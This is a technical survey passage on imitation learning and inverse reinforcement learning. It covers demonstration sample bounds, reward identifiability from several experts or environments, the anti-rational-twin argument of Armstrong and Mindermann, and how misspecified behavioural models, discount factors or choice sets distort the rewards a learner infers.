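A small average loss doesn't guarantee a small loss on the one data set a learner has. An imitator that loses 1 on half of all data sets and gains 1 on the other half has an average loss of zero. If the expert is optimal, no imitator can beat it, so the loss is never negative and gains can't offset losses in the average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 100 times its average at most 1 per cent of the time, so an average loss of 1/N guarantees a loss of at most 100/N on at least 99 per cent of data sets.

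On the four-state task, the same imitator also has a small average loss when the expert is not optimal. If the expert is optimal, the loss is also reliably small for a single data set. Rajaraman and colleagues add that a nearly optimal expert is good enough, since an imitator can beat such an expert only slightly.

### MIMIC-MIXTURE

Their algorithm MIMIC-MIXTURE extends this idea to any task with known transitions. It matches the expert's chance of being in one chosen state, the target, at one chosen step:

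1. It copies the expert's action in a set of states where that action is known.
2. Among the policies that do this, it finds one that reaches the target as often as possible and one that reaches it as rarely as possible.
3. The expert's own chance lies between these two, so some mixture of the policies would match it. If they reach the target 50 and 10 per cent of the time and the expert reaches it 20 per cent of the time, the imitator should follow the first policy in a quarter of episodes.
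4. The learner doesn't know the expert's chance, so it estimates the share from the demonstrations. It uses a ratio of two counts, where every demonstration in the smaller count is also in the larger one.

The estimated share always lies between 0 and 1, and its average is correct whenever the larger count isn't zero. The hard part of the proof is showing that the imitator can construct these counts without knowing what the expert does in unseen states. The imitator includes each demonstration at random, with probabilities that depend only on the known transitions, the actions it already knows and the actions in that demonstration. On average, the imitator's chance of reaching the target is within about 0.74/N of the expert's, regardless of H.

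Assuming that the expert is optimal has its clearest benefit in a task with three states, known transitions and a reward that arrives only at the last step. With N demonstrations from an optimal expert, an algorithm that combines MIMIC-MD and MIMIC-MIXTURE has a loss of about 1/N, up to logarithms, with probability 0.99. Without the assumption, no algorithm can reliably do better than order √H/N, where H is the episode length, and a learner that doesn't know the transitions faces a loss of order H/N. For a 100-step episode, these three losses are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner doesn't need to identify the terminal reward, although such a reward is easier to identify than a running one.

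With only three states, matching one target is enough. A state missing from the demonstrations is probably rare. Once the imitator matches the probability of one of the other two, the probability of the remaining state can't be far off, because the probabilities sum to 1.

With more states, a mixture built for one target may be wrong for another. A single policy that matched every target would have an average loss of order |S|H/N, the same as the lower bound for known transitions. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues left open whether such a policy always exists.

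Rajaraman and colleagues also describe how practical methods might use the assumption that the expert is optimal. Many imitation methods choose the policy that minimizes the worst shortfall against the expert over a set of candidate rewards. The assumption narrows this set from every reward within the limits to the feasible reward set. They class GAIL as a method that doesn't use the assumption and adversarial IRL as one that does. Based on theory rather than experiments, they suggest that using optimality could improve results considerably on long tasks.

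### Later results on long episodes

Ordinary adversarial imitation matches how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Adversarial Imitation Learning with Known and Unknown Transitions*, Xu, Li and Yu (2021) showed that this method can reach the H^(3/2) rate, as MIMIC-MD does, if the learner calculates the frequencies of fully observed trajectories from the known transitions instead of counting them. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that it could not. A learner that starts without knowing the transitions but can practise in the environment needs about as many demonstrations, plus a number of practice episodes that grows as H³.

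A larger change came when Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. For an expert that doesn't randomise, they prove that the loss is at most a constant times R log|Π|/N, where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers. The learner doesn't need to know the transitions, and the expert doesn't need to be optimal. The number of steps matters only through R and |Π|. With a fixed number of candidate policies per step, the rates are:

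| | Total reward at most 1 | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy at all steps | 1/N | H/N |
| Separate policy for each step | H/N | H²/N |

The proof uses the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting, and the learner can estimate it from the expert's trajectories. Disagreement lowers the total reward for an episode by at most R. Earlier proofs bounded the error rate per step and then multiplied by H to cover the whole episode.

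The bottom right of the table agrees with the 2020 result, whose hard tasks need an expert that changes its choices from step to step. If the expert at the four-state fork always made the same choice, one observation would reveal its policy whether or not it was optimal. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, as a neural network does. They ran tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, rescaling the total reward to remove the effect of episode length, and found that longer episodes did not increase the loss.

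They also prove that when every step can give a reward of up to 1, the loss is at least of order H/N in the worst case. Their example has only two states, two actions and two possible policies. The expert is optimal and uses the same policy at every step, and the bound holds even if the learner knows the transitions and can question the expert. Questioning the expert can still help when the expert has a separate policy for each step and mistakes are easy to recover from. If no single mistake lowers the expected total reward by more than μ, it reduces the H² rate to μH.

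The older worst case still applies. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes quadratic growth as unavoidable without such conditions, even for a learner that can query the expert. For robots with continuous movements, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues informally that some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable in general, because fitting the expert's actions only confirms that the learner matches the expert near the expert's own trajectories.

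Noise in the demonstrations makes long episodes much harder to imitate. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose action is replaced by a noisy one on some fraction of steps. The learner aims to do as well as the expert would without noise. If it has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the episode length H. With noise on 10 per cent of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 contains no noisy step. If the learner knows how the noise behaves and can ask the noisy expert what it would do in the states the imitator visits, a number of rounds proportional to H² is enough. In an experiment on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20 per cent noise, a method that queried the expert in this way did much better than behavior cloning.

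### How optimality affects the number of demonstrations

An expert that randomises can slow learning in another way. The bound of Foster and colleagues then has an extra term, proportional to

√(σ² log|Π| / N).

Here σ² adds up, over the steps, how much the Q of the expert's chosen action varies around its average in that state. The term containing σ² shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the 1/√N rate is unavoidable if a randomising expert may be suboptimal. But an optimal expert randomises only between actions with the same Q, so σ² is zero and the faster 1/N rate applies. The faster rate doesn't apply to the soft-optimal expert, because it sometimes takes actions with a lower Q.

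For adversarial imitation, the slower rate has a different cause, which is randomness in the environment. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a 1/N rate in deterministic environments but only 1/√N in random ones, even if the expert doesn't randomise.

The benefit of optimality is largest when the learner knows more about the possible rewards than about the expert's habits. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a one-step task of answering questions that may have many correct answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of valid written solutions, and the learner needs to produce only one. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known list of |ℛ| candidates and allow the demonstrator to choose among correct answers in any way. Maximum likelihood can fail here, because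 it tries to learn how the demonstrator picks among correct answers. Their own method has an error of at most about

√(Δ log|ℛ| / N) + log|ℛ| / N,

where Δ is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. With log|ℛ| = 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, this is 0.01 for an optimal demonstrator and 0.04 for one that falls short by 0.1.

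## How far do several experts or environments settle the reward?

Rewards that fit one environment equally well often predict different behaviour in another, so a learner who watches the same expert in a second environment can rule some of them out. The number of environments needed to identify the reward depends on whether the expert is optimal or soft-optimal, and on how freely the learner can change the environment.

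### What no environment can reveal

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a learner may fail to find an optimal expert's reward. In experimental unidentifiability, two rewards fit everything observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, so observing the expert in more environments can remove the ambiguity. In representational unidentifiability, two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment because they express the same incentives in different units.

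If a reward depends only on the state, multiplying it by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state's reward, including that of any absorbing state, does not change which policies are optimal in any environment. Optimal behavior therefore cannot distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also prove the converse, that two rewards that differ in any other way have different optimal policies in at least one environment. At best, a learner can recover the reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

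### A binary search over environments

An experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities, and who sees the expert's action in every state, can reach this limit quickly. The method of Amin and Singh needs only two actions:

1. Put the states into pairs. In each state, one action stays there and the other moves to the partner. The expert's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment tests all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
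2. Make the best and worst states absorbing. In every other state, let one action stay put and the other take a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. If the expert gambles, raise α for that state. If the expert stays, lower it. Each state has its own α, so one environment halves the uncertainty about all of them.

Suppose the rewards at the fork are 0 at S, 2 at L and 1 at R. An expert at R would be indifferent between staying and an even gamble between L and S, so the learner would place R at 0.5.

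The number of environments needed grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the gambles. But the later gambles bring the expert close to indifference, where a real person is most likely to choose wrongly, and the search never returns to a range it has excluded.

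### When the experimenter can only build walls

A psychologist who studies a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't make a step to the left land the mouse in the opposite corner. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent always heads for square x, though it may also place a smaller value on square y. Suppose new walls put x 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent now goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of x. If the agent still chose x when x was 10 steps away and y was 4, y could be worth at most 26 per cent of x.

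Amin and Singh choose among possible mazes by measuring the volume of the feasible reward set. For each maze, the learner works out the least informative behaviour it might see there, then picks the maze where even this behaviour would exclude the most volume. A new maze excludes less when the learner has already seen more, which limits how badly this greedy rule can do. To come within ε of what the best strategy could guarantee with n environments, the greedy rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

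The 2016 simulation used a 10-by-10 grid in which one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. Each method's score was its largest error on any square. With a single maze, the best of many attempts still had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two random rules. An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as a reward of 1, so random mazes did not reliably separate the squares worth 1 from those worth nothing. The learner could recover the rewards' absolute size because its upper limit, 10, happened to equal the true reward of the best square.

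### Two soft-optimal experts

A soft-optimal expert reveals the size of the differences in Q, so two environments can be enough. Suppose two experts share a reward and a known λ but have different transition probabilities, P and P̃, or different discount factors, γ and γ̃. Their policies are π and π̃, and their value functions are v and ṽ. The formula that Cao and colleagues prove for one expert then gives the same reward in two ways:

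r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

r(s, a) = λ log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward:

λ log [π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)] = ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′) − v(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The learner knows the left side. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. If one solution exists, any other differs from it by functions w and w̃ with

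w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every state and action.

Each side of this equation is a potential-shaping term in one of the environments. A change to the reward is therefore undetectable only if it is potential shaping in both. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation forces w or w̃ to be constant. They prove in Theorem 2 that such a pair determines the shared reward up to a constant, if a shared reward exists.

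In this small example, two experts together settle the reward. Each travels between towns A and B, choosing each day to stay or go to the other town. Staying in A earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns 0. Both travellers have λ = 1, but one is more patient.

| | Patient, γ = 0.9 | Impatient, γ̃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays when in A | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Stays when in B | 33.5% | 41.4% |

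Let D be how much more the patient traveller values being in A than in B, and D̃ the same for the impatient one.

- The reward for staying in A minus the reward for leaving it is ln(0.844/0.156) − 0.9D for one traveller and ln(0.794/0.206) − 0.5D̃ for the other. These must be equal, so 0.9D − 0.5D̃ = 0.34.
- The reward for staying in A minus the reward for staying in B is ln(0.844/0.335) + 0.1D, and also ln(0.794/0.414) + 0.5D̃. So 0.1D − 0.5D̃ = −0.27.

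Subtracting gives 0.8D = 0.61, so D is 0.76. Staying in A is then worth 0.92 + 0.08 = 1 more than staying in B, which is correct, and the other differences follow in the same way. We could not have worked out these differences from either traveller alone.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a pair that fails to identify the reward. Each cell shows the probabilities of going to states 1, 2 and 3.

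| From | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| State 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| State 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

In every state, both actions have the same probability of leading to state 3, so the expert can never trade a chance of reaching state 3 for a chance of reaching another state. Whatever two discount factors the experts have, there is a non-constant change to the reward that would not change either expert's behavior.

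In general, two experts who differ only in their discount factors reveal the reward if the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action are constants. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition under which a single expert reveals a reward that depends only on the state. A second expert with a different discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward doesn't depend on the action. Cao and colleagues simulated two such experts in an environment with 10 states and 5 actions. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, an optimiser recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth of those it made with one expert.

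### A test by matrix rank

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair doesn't tell a researcher how to check one. Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side, where the superscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments, and then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. It can never have rank 2n, because adding a constant to the reward is always invisible. In the failing example the rank is 4, one less than the 5 it needs. With three experts, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1. (When the learner has to estimate the transitions, passing the test isn't enough, because sampling error can hide a missing rank.)

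Passing the rank test seems to be common when the actions have varied effects. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A 10-by-10 grid also passed when the agent's moves were random 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other.

Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many experts the learner watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days raises the value of all actions equally, because no action affects the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such variable, which they call exogenous, rules out full identification, even if its probabilities differ between environments. Many practical tasks include such variables, since a single small decision-maker often has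 no effect on demand, prices or traffic.

The same example suggests that the learner doesn't need to identify the reward fully. A traveller who can't change the weather will behave the same way whether or not rain carries a bonus. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when every reward that fits the first two environments also gives the right policy in a third. This holds exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further, which the learner can check in advance by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

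They tested this on a grid with wind, where the state is the agent's position and one of four wind directions. Adding experts with different wind probabilities narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts, and adding more made no difference. The recovered reward was still wrong, but planning with it gave the right policy under new wind probabilities. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

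Rolland and colleagues' other example is a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, and two environments gave only 552. The researchers could still predict the firm's policy in a third environment with far more volatile productivity. Here too, an assumption about the form of the reward made it identifiable. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the learner recovered all three weights exactly.

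### Choosing environments without knowing the answer

The greedy rule requires estimating volumes in a space with one dimension per state, which is impractical for a robot. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose environments by the learner's expected loss. The learner holds a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss compared with the best policy for someone who knew the reward. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest.

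At the fork, suppose R gives 1, and L gives either 2 or 1.05 with equal probability. On the original roads, left is best in both cases, so the learner loses nothing by going left. If the left road had ten extra unpaid steps, right would be best in both cases. With four extra steps, the better road depends on the payment, and either choice loses 0.14 on average. No other length gives a higher expected loss, so the learner would ask the traveller to choose with four extra steps. The rule also avoids impossible environments, because all policies do equally well in them and so none loses anything.

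Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a maze that has three goals and several strips of lava. After three rounds of two demonstrations each, their method located all the goals and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Demonstrations in random mazes also failed to reveal some goals, and some of those mazes were impossible to solve.

For continuous control tasks, the method combines the idea with adversarial IRL. The learner had 50 demonstrations in total, either all from one base environment or spread over several of 20 possible environments with different walls, body shapes or gravity. The table gives average scores in 10 environments for which the learner had no demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

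| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Adversarial IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Adversarial IRL, base environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning, base environment only | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Varying the environments helped on all three robots, but choosing them carefully helped less consistently. Compared with random choice, it gained 18 points in the maze and 16 on Swimmer, where the standard errors were large, and did slightly worse on the other two robots. On Swimmer, copying the expert beat every method that inferred a reward, so the altered bodies and gravity can't have changed the best movements much. Choosing environments carefully also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

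### Experts who are known to fall short

Weaker experts in the same environment can help too, if the learner knows how weak they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume one optimal expert and several others, each of whom falls short of the optimal value by at most a known amount ξ in every state.

An optimal expert's behaviour leaves two things free: the value function and the loss A(s, a) from each action the expert avoids. A weaker expert's total shortfall is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by how often the weaker expert incurs it. This sum can't exceed ξ, so for each action that only the weaker expert takes,

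A(s, a) ≤ ξ / (d(s) π(a | s)).

Here π is the weaker expert's policy, and d(s) is its expected discounted number of visits to s. The bound holds for every starting state, so the learner can use the starting state that gives the most visits to s.

Suppose the rewards at the fork depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1. If the optimal traveller always goes left, the loss from going right could be anything from 0 to 0.9. Now add an apprentice who always goes right and falls short of the optimal traveller by at most ξ = 0.5. The loss is then at most 0.5, and r(L) exceeds r(R) by no more than 0.56. If the apprentice went right on only a quarter of trips, with the same ξ, the bound on the loss would be 2, which excludes nothing. An apprentice who copies the optimal traveller perfectly also excludes nothing. The most informative weaker experts act very differently from the optimal one but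 lose little reward by doing so.

The method sets only an upper limit on losses, so the zero reward still fits. It also takes more data, because the learner has to estimate every expert's policy. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is never statistically easier than with a single expert, and can be much harder when the weaker experts choose at random among many actions. A more basic difficulty is that ξ is hard to obtain. Like the known payoff of an exit, it is an amount of reward, and a learner who doesn't know the reward will seldom know how much of it someone has missed. Lap times would supply ξ only if they were all the drivers cared about.

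### When the expert does not start afresh

All methods that use several environments assume that the expert pursues the same reward in each and finds a new best policy each time. Simulated experts do this by construction. A mouse in a new maze, however, may explore before it looks for food, and the learner would then mistake its exploration for a preference for certain corners. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time, as in finance, but that works only if the expert has adapted before the learner starts recording.

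The learner can partly check the assumption that the experts share a reward. For a shared reward to exist, two experts' policies in a value-distinguishing pair must satisfy n(k − 2) + 1 separate conditions. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 31 conditions, so experts with different rewards would probably violate at least one. With two actions per state there is only one condition, however many states there are. In the two-town example, the log-odds of staying must change by equal and opposite amounts in A and B from the patient traveller to the impatient one.

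That one condition can hold despite serious mistakes. Suppose the learner believes that the impatient traveller's discount factor is 0.7 when it is really 0.5. The condition still holds, and some reward still fits both travellers perfectly. But the learner would infer that staying in A is worth 0.37 more than leaving it, when the true difference is 1, and that staying in B is worth 0.63 more than leaving it, when the true difference is 0. Choices alone don't generally reveal a discount factor, so comparing people with different patience is riskier than changing the roads.

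Someone who doesn't re-plan at all passes every check of this kind. If a person keeps the same choice probabilities in all environments, the log-policy reward, λ log π(a | s), fits their behavior in each environment with a value function of zero. In a value-distinguishing pair, it is the only reward that fits, up to a constant. The learner would conclude with complete confidence that the person enjoys the actions for their own sake.

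A third environment would not expose the error if the habit persisted there, but a known payment might. Suppose a traveller with λ = 1 goes left on 75 per cent of trips, both before and after the roads swap destinations. The learner infers a taste for the left road and predicts that, on the original roads, an extra payment of 1 at L would raise the share to 88 per cent. If the traveller goes left out of habit, the share would stay at 75 per cent.

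## What if the expert does not choose as the learner assumes?

A learner that assumes everyone plans will mistake an expert's habit of going left for a preference for the left road. The mistake comes from the learner's behavioural model, its assumption about how the expert turns a reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what happens when the learner must infer this model too.

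They describe a person as a pair, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy p(R), so every pair that produces this policy fits the demonstrations.

### The anti-rational twin

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Giving this planner the reward −R reverses the sign twice:

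−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Suppose a soft-optimal traveller gets 2.22 at L and 1 at R, and goes left 75 per cent of the time. A second traveller gets −2.22 at L and −1 at R, but chooses as a soft-optimal traveller would if every payment had the opposite sign. This traveller also goes left 75 per cent of the time, although R would be better for them. If the roads swap destinations, both go left 25 per cent of the time. Watching them in more environments therefore can't distinguish them, and a helper who mistook the first traveller for the second would send them to R, the worse goal for them.

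The demonstrations are compatible with every reward, because the expert could be using a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, if one goal has a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which, always picking the same goal may lose 2, while tossing a coin loses 1 on average.

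### Why simplicity doesn't help

We might hope that the true pair is the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. A few more lines of code are enough to compute its policy.
2. A few more lines turn that policy into a trivial pair. One example is a greedy planner, which considers only immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
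3. The trivial pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.
4. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so any pair and its twin are about equally complex.

A small difference in length could still matter. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But which twin has the shorter program may depend on whether the programming language describes maximising or minimising more briefly, which has nothing to do with the traveller.

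Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it would have to describe each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to separate how much each person wanted the chocolate from the effect of the digits. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. This argument for complexity is informal, but the problem of the twins doesn't depend on it.

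### What could separate the twins?

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the learner needs normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives. The identification theorems for soft-optimal experts also rely on a normative assumption, because they take the planner to be soft-optimal and so exclude the anti-rational twin.

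A fairly weak assumption, such as that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, is enough to exclude the twin. A stronger assumption isn't always better. A learner that prefers pairs in which the person is perfectly rational would rate the greedy pair highly, because that pair treats every mistake as intended.

The learner can also use knowledge of how people think. Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach is to learn how people plan from tasks where the reward is known. If chess players want to win, for example, their blunders are evidence of how they plan. The learner then has to assume that people plan similarly in tasks where the reward is unknown.

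Researchers can also ask people what they want, but the answers are behaviour too. "I prefer L" is evidence for L only if people usually know what they want and say so honestly. This is a much weaker assumption than that people choose optimally on every trip, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. Evidence about the computations in someone's brain might reveal more than behaviour does, since two planners can produce the same policy through different computations. Researchers would still have to decide which computations count as wanting something.

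### Which wrong models are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong the learner's model of the expert can be while the learner still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the process that actually produces the behaviour. If the true reward is R, the learner sees g(R) and infers some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). For f to be robust to g, R′ must always be equivalent to R. The learner must also infer an equivalent reward when f is correct, and f must be able to produce every policy that g can.

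Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

Besides the optimal and soft-optimal experts, the analysis also covers a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*). Here Q\* is the action's value if the expert acts optimally afterwards, so it excludes the entropy bonus from later choices.

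| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | Some, with no simple description | A wrong λ |

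Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates the most deviation from its assumptions about the expert, because the learner only has to identify the expert's most frequent action. The learner can therefore find the better road even if the traveller is inattentive, but it may misjudge how much better that road is.

A learner who assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational can infer the wrong reward if the expert is actually soft-optimal. Suppose a soft-optimal traveller chooses between two roads, with no discounting. The left road ends at L, which is worth 0.5, and the right road leads to a second fork between a café and a museum, each worth 0. With λ = 1, the entropy bonus makes the second fork worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the traveller goes right 55 per cent of the time. A learner who assumes the traveller is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that the café and the museum are each worth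 0.19 more than L, when each is actually worth 0.5 less.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The 2023 paper also shows that none of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. That result requires exact equivalence, and Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that nearly correct parameters would give nearly correct rewards. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, finds that this is not guaranteed.

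The distance between two rewards is measured by removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, scaling both rewards to the same length, and comparing what is left. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, and actions affect what happens next, the distance between the learned reward and the expert's can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

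Their explanation uses a task with three states, to which we can add numbers. A traveller can go home for a reward of 0 or take a hard road to state L. Taking the road has a reward of −97, and L gives a reward of 100 one step later. The traveller is soft-optimal with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9.

1. The road is worth −97 + 0.95 × 100 = −2 to the traveller, who takes it 12 per cent of the time.
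2. The learner correctly infers from this frequency that the road is worth 2 less than going home.
3. The learner knows about the payment of 100, but values it at 90. It therefore infers that the effort has a reward of −92.
4. Someone now offers the traveller 95 on setting out, instead of 100 at L. To the traveller the offers are equally good, so they still take the road 12 per cent of the time.
5. The learner calculates that the road is now worth 95 − 92 = 3, and predicts that the traveller will take it 95 per cent of the time.

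The error in the inferred effort is the difference between the discount factors times the delayed payment, or 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the discount factors differed by 0.001, a delayed payment of 5,000 would cause the same error. Any difference, however small, can cause a large error because the theorem allows rewards of any size. If payments in this task were capped at 10, a difference of 0.001 would cause an error of at most 0.01.

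Transition probabilities cause a similar problem. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right then earns an average of 1 under either reward. If the corresponding moves to the left earn the negatives of these amounts, the expert behaves identically under both rewards. If the grid stops being slippery, an expert with the first reward still goes right, but one with the second goes left. A learner who didn't know the grid was slippery could not anticipate this change.

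Even if the reward depends only on the state and action, a learner with a wrong transition model miscalculates the average value of the next state and adds the error to the reward it infers.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. For example, a traveller with λ = 1 whose Q-value is 0.02 higher for the left road goes left 50.5 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference goes left 49.5 per cent of the time. The distance between their rewards is 1, the largest possible. The error matters less than this distance suggests, because the measure ignores scale and taking the wrong road here loses only 0.02.

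### Options that the expert never considered

The expert and the learner may also disagree about which options exist. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

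This problem can arise whenever an experimenter adds a road or an exit. In the one-state task with an exit that pays 0, an expert who leaves 20 per cent of the time reveals a reward of −0.062 for staying. If the expert notices the exit only half the time, but plans as though they will always notice it, they leave 10 per cent of the time. The learner then calculates V = −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and a reward of 0.125 for staying, so it wrongly concludes that the expert likes staying, although they slightly dislike it.

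Freedman and colleagues simulated such disagreements on four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best trajectory from their own list, and a robot inferred the reward using a different list. The table shows the robot's mean loss compared with a robot that knew the person's list.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best option is on both lists | Best option is only on the robot's list |
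|---|---|---|
| Shorter, with nothing added | 0.04 | Impossible |
| Longer, with nothing missing | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some options missing and others added | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so most disagreements did no harm, but a few did a lot. A longer list can even help. If the option the person chose is the best on both lists, it is better than everything the robot added, so the extra comparisons give the robot correct information.

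The harm is greatest when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only bad routes and took the least bad. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long trip through lava. This can't happen if the list includes all of the person's options and at least one is worse than their choice. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list. This doesn't always work, because a list can also be too long, as in the peanut example. An experimenter who adds a road could have the traveller use it once before recording begins.

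### A wrong discount factor can copy better

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that using a discount factor lower than the expert's can improve imitation. They ran two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid task where the expert's discount factor was 0.99. For each inferred reward, they counted the states in which planning with it gave a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data they tried.

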